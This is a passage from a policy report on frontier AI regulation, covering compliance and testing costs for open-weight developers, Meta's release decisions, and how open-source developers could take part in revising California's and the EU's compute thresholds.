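Illinois's yearly audit will cost more. The requirement begins in 2028, or 90 days after a large developer first qualifies if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). There appears to be no official cost estimate, and the price will depend on how much the auditor has to verify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the higher levels, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. *Show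 Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that Illinois's audits check whether companies meet their own standards, so they will probably be among the less demanding. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit, so even a $5 million one would cost them less than 1 percent of their revenue.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher estimates, under which the EU AI Act could add up to 17 percent to the cost of an AI system, or as much as €400,000 for some types. These figures are for AI systems, such as a company's finished product, not for frontier models. The 17 percent figure comes from a 2021 study, which predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

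The estimates leave out worst-case fine-tuning tests, which could be an open-weight developer's largest expense. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. If a regulator made every developer spend that much, the test would add between 7 and 70 percent to the chip rental for a 10^25 run. A regulator could instead set the attacker's budget as a share of the model's training compute. At one percent, the budget for a 10^25 run would be about $139,000. This would be cheaper for small developers, but the share would have to be higher if evaluators found that a model kept getting more dangerous with more fine-tuning.

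### Costs for developers the law does not cover

None of these estimates includes the burden on developers that a mandate doesn't cover. A start-up below every threshold may still pay a lawyer to confirm that it has no duties, or hesitate over a larger training run because the thresholds could change. If the developers whose models it uses stop publishing weights, it has to pay for a closed model or settle for an older open one.

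Start-ups can suffer that last loss without any regulation. In April 2026, Meta released its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights. *Life After Llama* links the release to Meta's ambitions for its own products and reports that it worried developers who had built on the company's open Llama models. A mandate that caused a similar change would do similar harm to developers, even if the test cost Meta little.

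Secrecy can also burden small developers. In August 2026, smaller and open-source laboratories complained that they could not see the federal review framework, which officials had discussed with only a handful of companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that they worried the framework would entrench closed models by making them "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Others thought that leaving open models out of the framework would help developers trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles.

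Both effects are possible. A bank choosing a model may prefer one that the government has reviewed, an advantage open-weight developers can't get if they are unable to enter the review. Publishing the framework and letting any developer volunteer would cost the government little. Supporters of regulation also wanted the framework published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work".

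### Whether rules have changed what developers publish

Meta, the usual example of a company that regulation drives away, refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Its refusal shows that it disliked the code, but not that it withheld a model because of it, since companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, possibly at greater cost. Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, a French start-up that publishes many of its models' weights, agreed to follow the code, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

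A year earlier, in July 2024, Meta did say it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its main complaint was about data protection law and whether it could train on Europeans' data. This is good evidence that legal uncertainty can keep an open release out of a region, but weak evidence about the effect of testing duties, which did not yet apply.

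Competition explains Meta's decisions about open weights since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 better than the law does, although the American record looks better for regulation at first. Meta closed Muse Spark in April but returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of American open-source AI and promised to open a larger model. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 was in force throughout, so it cannot explain both the closing and the reopening. The White House may also have influenced the reopening, since it told companies six days before the August release that its review would exclude open models.

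In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. In this case, an internal assessment, at least, was compatible with a large open release.

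This release is still a poor test of SB 53, because Muse Spark Open almost certainly falls below the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. By the usual formula, its training would have passed that threshold only after almost 400 trillion tokens. Open models kept appearing in 2026, but most of them, including Kimi K3, almost certainly fall below the threshold too, and many came from Chinese companies that may pay little attention to California.

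Meta also kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, or whether Meta would have published the model without any regulation. A company has reason to blame safety or regulators if it closes its best model to make money, and may prefer to talk about its products if it fears regulators.

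Better evidence would come from comparing similar developers just above and just below a threshold, before and after a law takes effect, but few developers are close enough to any threshold for this comparison yet. In the meantime, regulators could ask covered companies how many hours they spend on compliance, and ask open-weight developers which planned releases they cancelled and why. Respondents would have a stake in their answers, but a regulator could check the hours against payroll records and the cancelled plans against documents written at the time.

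### How the definition of openness affects developers' choices

Evidence is scarce, but theory can at least clarify which rules would push developers towards closed models. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses laws that spare a developer some costs if its model counts as open source. In the paper, a "generalist" company has built a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" company could fine-tune it for a particular field. A regulator sets θ, how open a model must be to qualify on a scale from 0 to 1, and p, the cost to a generalist whose model falls short. The two companies agree how to share revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

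Opening a model costs the generalist much of its revenue and the work of preparing a release, including managing safety risks. In return it saves on hosting and gains reputation. Rearranged slightly, the formula that Qiu and colleagues derive for the cost at which the generalist is indifferent between opening and staying closed is:

p = θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁]

Here α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist improves it, δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, ε is the reputational benefit and c is the cost of hosting. If the regulator's p is lower than this threshold, the generalist keeps its model closed. The required p rises with the openness the regulator demands and with the quality of the original model.

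If the original model is weak, a well-chosen rule can make both companies better off, because the specialist improves the model so much that there is more revenue to share. If the model is strong, a rule can still get the generalist to open it, but the specialist gains at the generalist's expense. If θ is too high relative to the cost of falling short, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays that cost, which leaves both companies worse off without making the model any more open. When both θ and p are very high, the generalist doesn't release the model at all.

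Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out competition between generalists and any safety risk from more capable open models. It also reduces openness to a single number, although a developer might publish all its weights and none of its data. The model is useful for showing the direction of an incentive, but regulators should not take a value for p from it.

In their game only closed models pay p, as with the EU's documentation exemption. For a given division of revenue, a testing mandate that cost the same for open and closed models would lower the generalist's profit equally at every level of openness. It could stop a release that was barely worthwhile, but it would not favour a closed one. The mandate would favour closed models only if open ones needed more expensive tests or were more likely to fail. Both are probable, since an open-weight developer has to test for what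 people who modify the model might do. That is a good reason to subsidise the extra testing instead of waiving it.

The model also suggests that an exemption from paperwork will rarely persuade a leading company to give away its best work. The EU does not offer even that at the frontier, because its open-source exemption excludes models with systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, made this point in September, when Meta would not say whether it planned to open Muse Spark 1.3.

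### Making compliance cheaper

The simplest way to reduce the burden on small developers is to exempt companies below a revenue floor. California legislators added a $100 million floor to SB 53 in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September they had raised it to $500 million, dropped the audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Using Epoch AI's data from May 2026, CSIS found that the resulting law would in practice cover only three models, from xAI and OpenAI. A floor that high protects small developers, but it exempts them regardless of how dangerous their models are.

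Exemptions for universities are narrower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act's exemption covers only academic research. The exemption does not cover non-profit laboratories such as Ai2 and EleutherAI, which do similar work. And if a university published the weights of a frontier model, people could misuse them as easily as a company's. Legislators would do better to exempt anyone's research on models that stay inside the laboratory, and to require a test before anyone publishes the weights of a model above the threshold.

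Simplifying small developers' duties can cut their costs a lot without weakening safety testing. Documentation and quality management account for 37 percent of The Future Society's cost estimate at 10^25 FLOP and 44 percent at 10^24. A regulator could let small developers replace most of this work with a short form and a model card. SB 53 simplifies the wrong part for this purpose, because its basic report doesn't require smaller developers to assess catastrophic risk.

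A government laboratory could run the tests for free. CAISI already has testing agreements with five large companies. OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI and making it the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the plan. Government evaluators can use classified weapons knowledge that a small developer could never obtain. However, a busy agency might test the largest companies' models first, and a month's delay matters more to a start-up with one product than to a large company. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting the agency a deadline and letting the developer use an accredited private evaluator if the agency missed it.

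Developers who choose and pay their own evaluators may get lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues note that this arrangement has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and want AI companies to move to payment models that avoid it. One option is a fund that large developers would pay into in proportion to their computing or revenue, with the regulator assigning the evaluators. At The Future Society's price of about €138,000 for an outside evaluation at 10^25 FLOP, testing 20 models a year would cost about €2.8 million. The largest companies could easily cover even ten times that. They would object to subsidising competitors who give their models away, and might expect a say in the tests in return, so the fund would need a board they did not control.

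Public computing would help with a different expense. SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing that would preferably be housed within the University of California. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, but the project depends on funding from the legislature. Even a well-funded cluster would not supply biologists or security experts, and salaries make up most of The Future Society's estimate of the cost of internal evaluation. The cluster would be most useful for the worst-case fine-tuning that open-weight models need.

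Regulators could also publish the tests, with code and instructions, so that a small team could run them in days instead of designing its own. But developers could then train their models on the questions, so that unsafe models pass, and questions about making pathogens could teach readers something dangerous. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible where feasible but also protected against gaming. A sensible compromise would be to publish the methods, the pass mark and a practice set, and to keep the real questions with an evaluator who runs them on the developer's machines. Small developers could then find out whether their model was likely to pass before spending most of their budget on training it.

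## Giving open-source developers a formal role in revising the criteria

A small developer can plan around a published threshold or pass mark only until it changes. California legislators have tried two ways of giving open-source developers a say in such changes. SB 1047 would have reserved a seat for the open-source community on a board that had to approve every new compute threshold. SB 53, California's current law, requires officials to consider the community's views, but they can only make recommendations.

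### Why the criteria need revising

Every threshold eventually becomes obsolete, as Arnold and Bernardo told California's expert group in 2025, so legislators should plan from the start for quick and regular updates. The group agreed in its draft report, quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, that thresholds should be "readily updated to avoid ossification". Even the free-market Reason Foundation argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the value of SB 53 depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

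A fixed compute threshold works less well over time because more models cross it as developers spend more on training, and better training methods produce more capable models below it.

Officials would have to keep raising the threshold to cover only the leading models, but keep lowering it to continue covering models with a particular dangerous ability.

Whether a revision helps open-source developers therefore depends on the goal the statute sets for officials. Under SB 53, officials are to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so a developer whose model is well behind the frontier has a strong argument for exemption, even if the model is dangerous. Under SB 1047, they would have had to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, which would have favoured a developer with a leading but harmless model.

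Giving open-source developers a formal role in revising the criteria addresses part of their objection to mandates, which is the fear that officials will move the threshold without warning or understanding. Ng had that fear about SB 1047, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked for the criteria to be updated regularly in consultation with the open-source community. Developers of open models can also catch technical mistakes, such as estimating a model's training compute from its total parameters instead of its active ones.

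A formal role in revising the criteria doesn't address the objection of people who oppose regulating models at all, as Ng did. It also wouldn't change statutory duties, such as SB 1047's duty of care for derivatives.

### From comment to veto

The table lists the possible roles from weakest to strongest.

| Role | What officials must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Accept submissions | California's consultation on its 2025 draft report |
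| Mandatory consideration | Take submissions into account | SB 53's yearly review |
| Advisory seat | Hear a member's advice while they draft | The expert group for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act |
| Vote | Win a majority, with or without that member | SB 1047's board |
| Veto | Obtain consent | None in SB 1047, SB 53 or the EU's AI Act |

Officials can receive many public comments without having to act on them. California's expert group received more than 100 comments on its draft report, including industry warnings about chilling open-source development, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. In its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, the AI Alliance complained that the draft discussed open source only in connection with transparency and neglected its other benefits. It also asked for flexible policies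 that encourage open research.

A duty to consider comments is stronger if officials must also explain their decision, because critics can use the explanation to show whether officials ignored evidence. If officials do not have to explain, they can comply by reading a submission and setting it aside.

An open-source member of a board that revises the criteria would probably have more influence before a vote, by reading drafts, asking staff for evidence and persuading colleagues, than by voting. On a nine-member board that decides by simple majority, one member's vote changes the result only when the other eight split four to four. That would happen 27 percent of the time if each of the eight were equally likely to vote either way, and less than 5 percent of the time if each had an 80 percent chance of supporting the agency's proposal.

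A veto for the open-source member is hard to justify, even though it would always carry weight. Developers would be deciding whether a safety rule applied to them, and a member who opposed any mandate could block every revision. Even open-source developers might regret this, since more of their models would cross an unchanged threshold each year. It would be better to let the member send a proposal back once, with written reasons that the agency must answer before the board votes.

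### SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models

The final text of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models in January 2026. The Governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of any background.

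The state's Government Operations Agency would have written the regulations, which would have taken effect only if the board approved them. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the agency would have had to update two compute thresholds, one for newly trained models and one for fine-tuned versions of covered models. It would have had to consider the compute used to train models already identified as dangerous, similar federal thresholds, and input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government.

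Open-source developers could therefore have influenced a threshold in two ways, by giving evidence to the agency and through their board member's vote. The board would also have had to approve the agency's yearly audit rules and its guidance on developers' duties. The guidance might have mattered more than the threshold, because it could have explained what "reasonable care" meant for a developer that publishes weights. Critics said nobody could tell this from the bill.

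If the agency missed its first deadline, the original thresholds of 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 would have stayed in force until it acted. The bill didn't specify what would happen if the board rejected a proposal, but presumably the existing thresholds would have stayed in force then too.

The fixed cost floors limited how far any vote could extend the law. At the $2 per chip-hour used in earlier examples, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Even if the board had approved a threshold of 10^24, a new model trained with fewer operations than that would have stayed exempt because it cost less than $100 million. The floors gave non-profits strong protection from an overreaching board, but they would also have stopped the board from covering a model like Kimi K3, however dangerous it proved in tests.

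The open-source member would have been less independent than the bill implied. Members could not take instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them could dismiss them at any time. The Governor's five appointees would also have formed a majority. A drafter could make members more independent by giving them fixed terms and allowing dismissal only for misconduct.

### Who could have held the seat

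The bill did not define "the open-source community". Read literally, the phrase included both a researcher at EleutherAI and a Linux programmer who had never trained a model. The conflict-of-interest rules excluded anyone with a financial interest in an entity "subject to regulation by the board", either when they were appointed or during their term.

That clearly meant developers of covered models and probably their auditors. It may also have meant companies with very large computing clusters, which had their own duties under the bill. A cluster counted if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the peak speed given earlier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could plausibly have qualified, but a university or Hugging Face almost certainly would not have.

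| Candidate | Eligible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta engineer who works on open models | No, once Meta had a covered model | Salary and shares |
| Volunteer with a day job at Google | No, once Google had a covered model | Salary and shares |
| Researcher at EleutherAI or Ai2 | Probably | Their models were far below the threshold |
| Hugging Face employee | Probably | Hosting a model did not make a company its developer |
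| Founder of a start-up that fine-tunes open models | Probably | The start-up would have had to pass the fine-tuning threshold to be regulated |
| Mozilla employee | Uncertain | Mozilla has long earned most of its income from a search deal with Google |

The Mozilla case is uncertain because the bill also required members to be free of "direct and indirect external influence". An employer's dependence on a regulated company might count as indirect influence, though a strict reading would disqualify many people at non-profits that accept corporate donations. The bill didn't specify whether shares in a retirement fund counted as a financial interest. Drafters should exempt small holdings in diversified funds, or the rule will exclude people with no real conflict.

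These rules would have kept Meta from using the seat to speak for everyone else. They also applied to the industry seat, so no OpenAI or Anthropic employee could have held it once their company had a covered model. But few people outside the largest companies have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the board might have had no member with experience of the work it was regulating. It could have reduced this problem by inviting the companies' engineers to give evidence without a vote.

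### SB 53's yearly review

Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and replaced it with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. The five groups the committee listed as opposing the bill or wanting further amendments were all business or technology associations, such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce.

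Under Section 22757.14 of California's *Business and Professions Code*, the state's Department of Technology must review three definitions: what counts as a frontier model, who counts as a frontier developer, and which of those developers count as large. The department must consider input from "academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities", but it can only recommend changes. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, updates take effect only if the Legislature adopts them.

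This protects developers from a sudden change by a single official, because a new threshold needs a public bill, votes in both houses and usually the Governor's signature. But open-source developers have a formal role only at the stage when nobody is making a binding decision. Volunteer projects usually can't afford lobbyists to follow a bill through the Legislature, as large companies can.

The Department must also weigh similar federal and international thresholds, how simple a definition is, whether developers can tell before training that it will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The last three favour compute thresholds over capability tests. Open-source developers could contribute evidence on verification, since some publish the token counts that outsiders need to calculate training compute.

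SB 53 does create seats on a different body, a 14-member consortium to plan the CalCompute cluster. Universities and laboratories get four seats, labour organisations three, other stakeholder groups three and technology experts four. An open-source developer could serve as one of the experts, but no seat is reserved for one.

### The first review cycle

For the first review, the California Department of Technology accepted input only through an online form and only before June 1, 2026. The form had a section for each of the three definitions and one for anything else. Individuals and organisations could respond, and the Department offered sessions on how to do so. It said it might publish all the responses with respondents' names, but it doesn't appear to have published them, so outsiders can't tell whether any open-source developer responded.

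Justin Curl had suggested two questions for the review six months earlier. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asked whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model should count the compute used to train the original. He worried that this could make a frontier developer of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. His solution was to count all the compute but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business. (He also wrote that the Department could update the definition itself, which overstates its power.)

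Airbnb is unlikely to reach today's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If it started from Qwen2.5 72B, which took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, it would have to add almost 12 times that much compute. If California lowered the threshold to 10^25, Airbnb would need to add only about a quarter of the original amount, which would cost roughly $3 million. Regulators therefore need to consider the two changes together, and open-source developers who support one might reasonably oppose the other.

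Curl also asked whether a distilled model's total should include the compute of the "teacher" model whose outputs the developer trained on. Counting it would be difficult for open-weight developers who use data that other people generated, since they may not know which models produced it. People who assemble such datasets could tell the Department whether the rule would be workable.

The Department's report is due by January 1, 2027. California's online record of the reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026.

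Meanwhile, Governor Newsom began a faster process on September 18, 2026. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with "national experts". The order listed four subjects: evaluators stationed inside laboratories, independent verification of companies' reports, a kill switch, and a broader definition of safety incidents. It did not list the definition of a frontier model or mention open-source developers.

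The Governor of California announced the results on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement names four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and three professors, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. It doesn't describe any of them as an open-source developer. Its main recommendations leave out the Department's review but include state standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that wording would apply the standards regardless of the threshold and could extend them to small start-ups that publish weights.

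Eight days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had published its own report on carrying out SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (2026). In it, Ziosi and twelve co-writers wrote that deciding which companies to cover is one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. They explained that acting too soon can entrench bad policies, while waiting can leave society exposed, and that SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence for later laws.

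Legislators introduced AB 1, with its lower threshold of 10^25, more than three weeks before the Department's report was due. There is a good case for that figure, and they may have thought the risks too urgent to wait. But the review that people contributed to when they filled in the form in May might no longer affect the threshold, the most important number in the law. Legislators could correct this by asking the Department to publish the submissions before the vote on AB 1.

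### European precedents and other proposals

The European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds without a new statute. The Center for Data Innovation points out that Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend them by delegated act, which is a rule it makes under a power granted by legislation, and that the article lists algorithmic and hardware efficiency as reasons for doing so. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can each block a delegated act within a limited period. This procedure is quicker than California's and still lets elected politicians stop a bad change, but it gives open-source developers no vote.

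The AI Act also created two advisory bodies. A scientific panel of experts can alert the Commission's AI Office to a model that may pose systemic risk. Its members must be independent of AI companies, so an academic who works on open models could join but a Meta employee could not. An advisory forum brings together industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academics. Open-source developers could belong to several of these categories, but none is specifically for them.

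Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the voluntary Code of Practice. Independent chairs wrote successive drafts and participants commented on them, so open-source developers could respond to actual wording, which is much more useful than answering a general questionnaire. But the chairs decided what to keep, and organisations with full-time policy staff could follow every draft more easily than volunteers could.

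The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices, is a better precedent for reserving seats. It requires the Commission to consult the open-source software community, among other groups, and the Commission's expert group on the law includes open-source organisations. The Act also creates a legal category, "stewards", for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, so officials can identify which organisations to approach. An AI law could create a similar category for non-profits that maintain open models or the tools for training them, although that would leave out people who work alone.

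Anthropic proposed in June that a US federal agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with input from industry, academia, government and civil society. SB 53 has a similar list, but it includes the open-source community instead of civil society. Mozilla could take part as civil society and Meta as industry, but a volunteer who publishes fine-tuned models might not fit either category. Congress could fix this by adding open-source developers to Anthropic's list. Anthropic also wants procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against agencies having too much discretion, and a seat reserved for open-source developers could be one of the structural safeguards.

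The Center for Data Innovation proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with the private sector. Consulting only companies would leave out the nonprofits EleutherAI and Ai2, which know more about fully open training than most companies do.

A federal agency would also face a legal difficulty in revising the criteria. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that the end of *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, has made it harder to update regulatory definitions quickly. Congress would therefore need to say clearly that the agency may change the threshold and within what limits. Otherwise, a company with good lawyers could influence the threshold more by suing than an open-source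 developer could by having a seat in the revision process.

### Choosing a representative

Open-source developers have no membership list and hold no elections, so whoever fills a seat will represent some of them better than others. For instance, the AI Alliance's submission to California's expert group gave five examples of open models, three of them from IBM, one of the alliance's members. All five were built for particular fields, such as computer code, semiconductors or satellite images. The alliance is entitled to promote these models, but they provide little evidence of how a frontier threshold would affect a non-profit that trains general-purpose models.

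Large companies that publish weights could easily dominate. Meta might accept an expensive test that would burden its smaller competitors, or oppose a cheap one that would apply only to companies its size, and could present either position as the community's. The Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open-weight models also have relevant experience, and a regulator can use their technical reports even though a California governor is unlikely to appoint one of their employees.

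Several open-source organisations with different funders could nominate candidates, and the regulator could require nominees to have recently published weights, training data or code under an open licence. This would exclude people who only invest in open models or lobby for them. Two seats would be better than one, because people who train models from scratch and people who modify them sometimes have opposing interests. For example, original developers benefit if modifiers become responsible for their versions early, but modifiers would prefer to take on that responsibility late or not at all.

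Conflicts of interest can also arise after someone leaves a board. Carnegie's report discloses that since finishing their work, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they show how often people in this small field move between AI companies, government and policy work. SB 1047's ban on financial interests would have ended with a member's term. Anthropic suggests "cooling-off periods" for independent evaluators who change jobs, and a one-year period would suit board members too. A longer period would deter volunteers, who depend on outside employment.

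Volunteers also need to be paid for serving on a board. SB 1047 set no salary for board members, which would have favoured candidates whose employers gave them time off. If the work took 200 hours a year, it would cost about $30,000 per member at the $148 hourly rate Rinehart used for consultants. For people who only want to comment, a regulator could publish a short list of specific questions, hold meetings online, and accept proposed changes to the text on a site like GitHub, where many programmers already review each other's work.

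Secrecy is harder to overcome because the federal review uses classified benchmarks and an unpublished framework. Many open-source contributors could not get a security clearance, particularly those who are not American citizens. A representative with a clearance could check the officials' work but could not tell other developers what they had seen, and so could not consult the people they were supposed to represent.

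If regulators keep only the real test questions and answers secret, open-source members can help revise everything else without a security clearance. A small panel with clearances, including someone who has worked on open models, could check whether the secret questions match the published method and make its findings public.

### A model revision cycle

A yearly cycle could combine SB 1047's board with stronger duties to publish evidence and answer objections.

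| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| January 15 | The agency publishes test results, estimated training compute, compliance costs and known mistakes from the past year |
| March 1 | The agency proposes new criteria, or no change, and gives its reasons |
| April 30 | Comments close |
| June 30 | The agency publishes the comments and a reasoned reply to each distinct objection |
| July 31 | Last day for the open-source members to send the proposal back once |
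| September 30 | The board votes |
| January 1 | New criteria apply to training runs that start on or after this date |

If the agency proposed lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, its evidence might include the compute estimate for Kimi K3 and the British hacking tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would also have to list the harmless models that the lower threshold would have covered and estimate what testing them would have cost.

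A non-profit laboratory objects that the rule would cover academic work. The agency rejects the objection because training Ai2's OLMo 2 32B took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so a similar laboratory could use eight times as much and remain exempt. It promises to reconsider if a non-profit plans a training run above 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Volunteers who pool their chips over the internet object that slow connections waste much of their compute. The agency accepts this, citing Rahman's estimates. It changes the proposal so that developers who can document the difference need to count only the compute that a single data centre would have needed to train an equally good model.

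A trade association objects to regulating models at all. The agency replies that the statute has already settled that question and that only the Legislature can change it. The reply won't satisfy the association, but it is more honest than implying that the agency might have agreed.

In a useful reply, the agency states whether it accepts the objection, what evidence it relied on, and what new evidence would change its mind. It can answer identical form letters with a single reply, so a campaign like the one against SB 1047 would not overwhelm the staff. The open-source members can send the proposal back if the agency has avoided an objection, but not just because they disagree with the answer.

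An annual review of the criteria can be too slow. California's expert group suggested revisiting thresholds annually or when major advances occur, according to Farella Braun + Martel, but SB 53 requires only the annual review. A regulator could start a 60-day review whenever tests find severe capabilities in a model below the threshold. Developers could also request one by showing that the criteria cover models with no dangerous capabilities.

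The statute also has to specify what happens if no one revises the threshold. Under SB 1047, the old threshold would have stayed in force, which would have benefited anyone who preferred it and could delay a decision. If the threshold expired instead, opponents of the mandate would have a reason to delay until no rule was left.

A better default would put the agency's proposal into effect if the board missed its deadline, as long as the proposal changed the threshold by no more than a factor of three. A cut from 10^26 to 4 × 10^25, to offset an efficiency gain like Moonshot's, could take effect without a vote, while a cut to 10^25 would need the board's approval. If the agency proposed nothing by March 1, the old threshold would continue for another year, but any developer or member of the public could ask a court to order the review.
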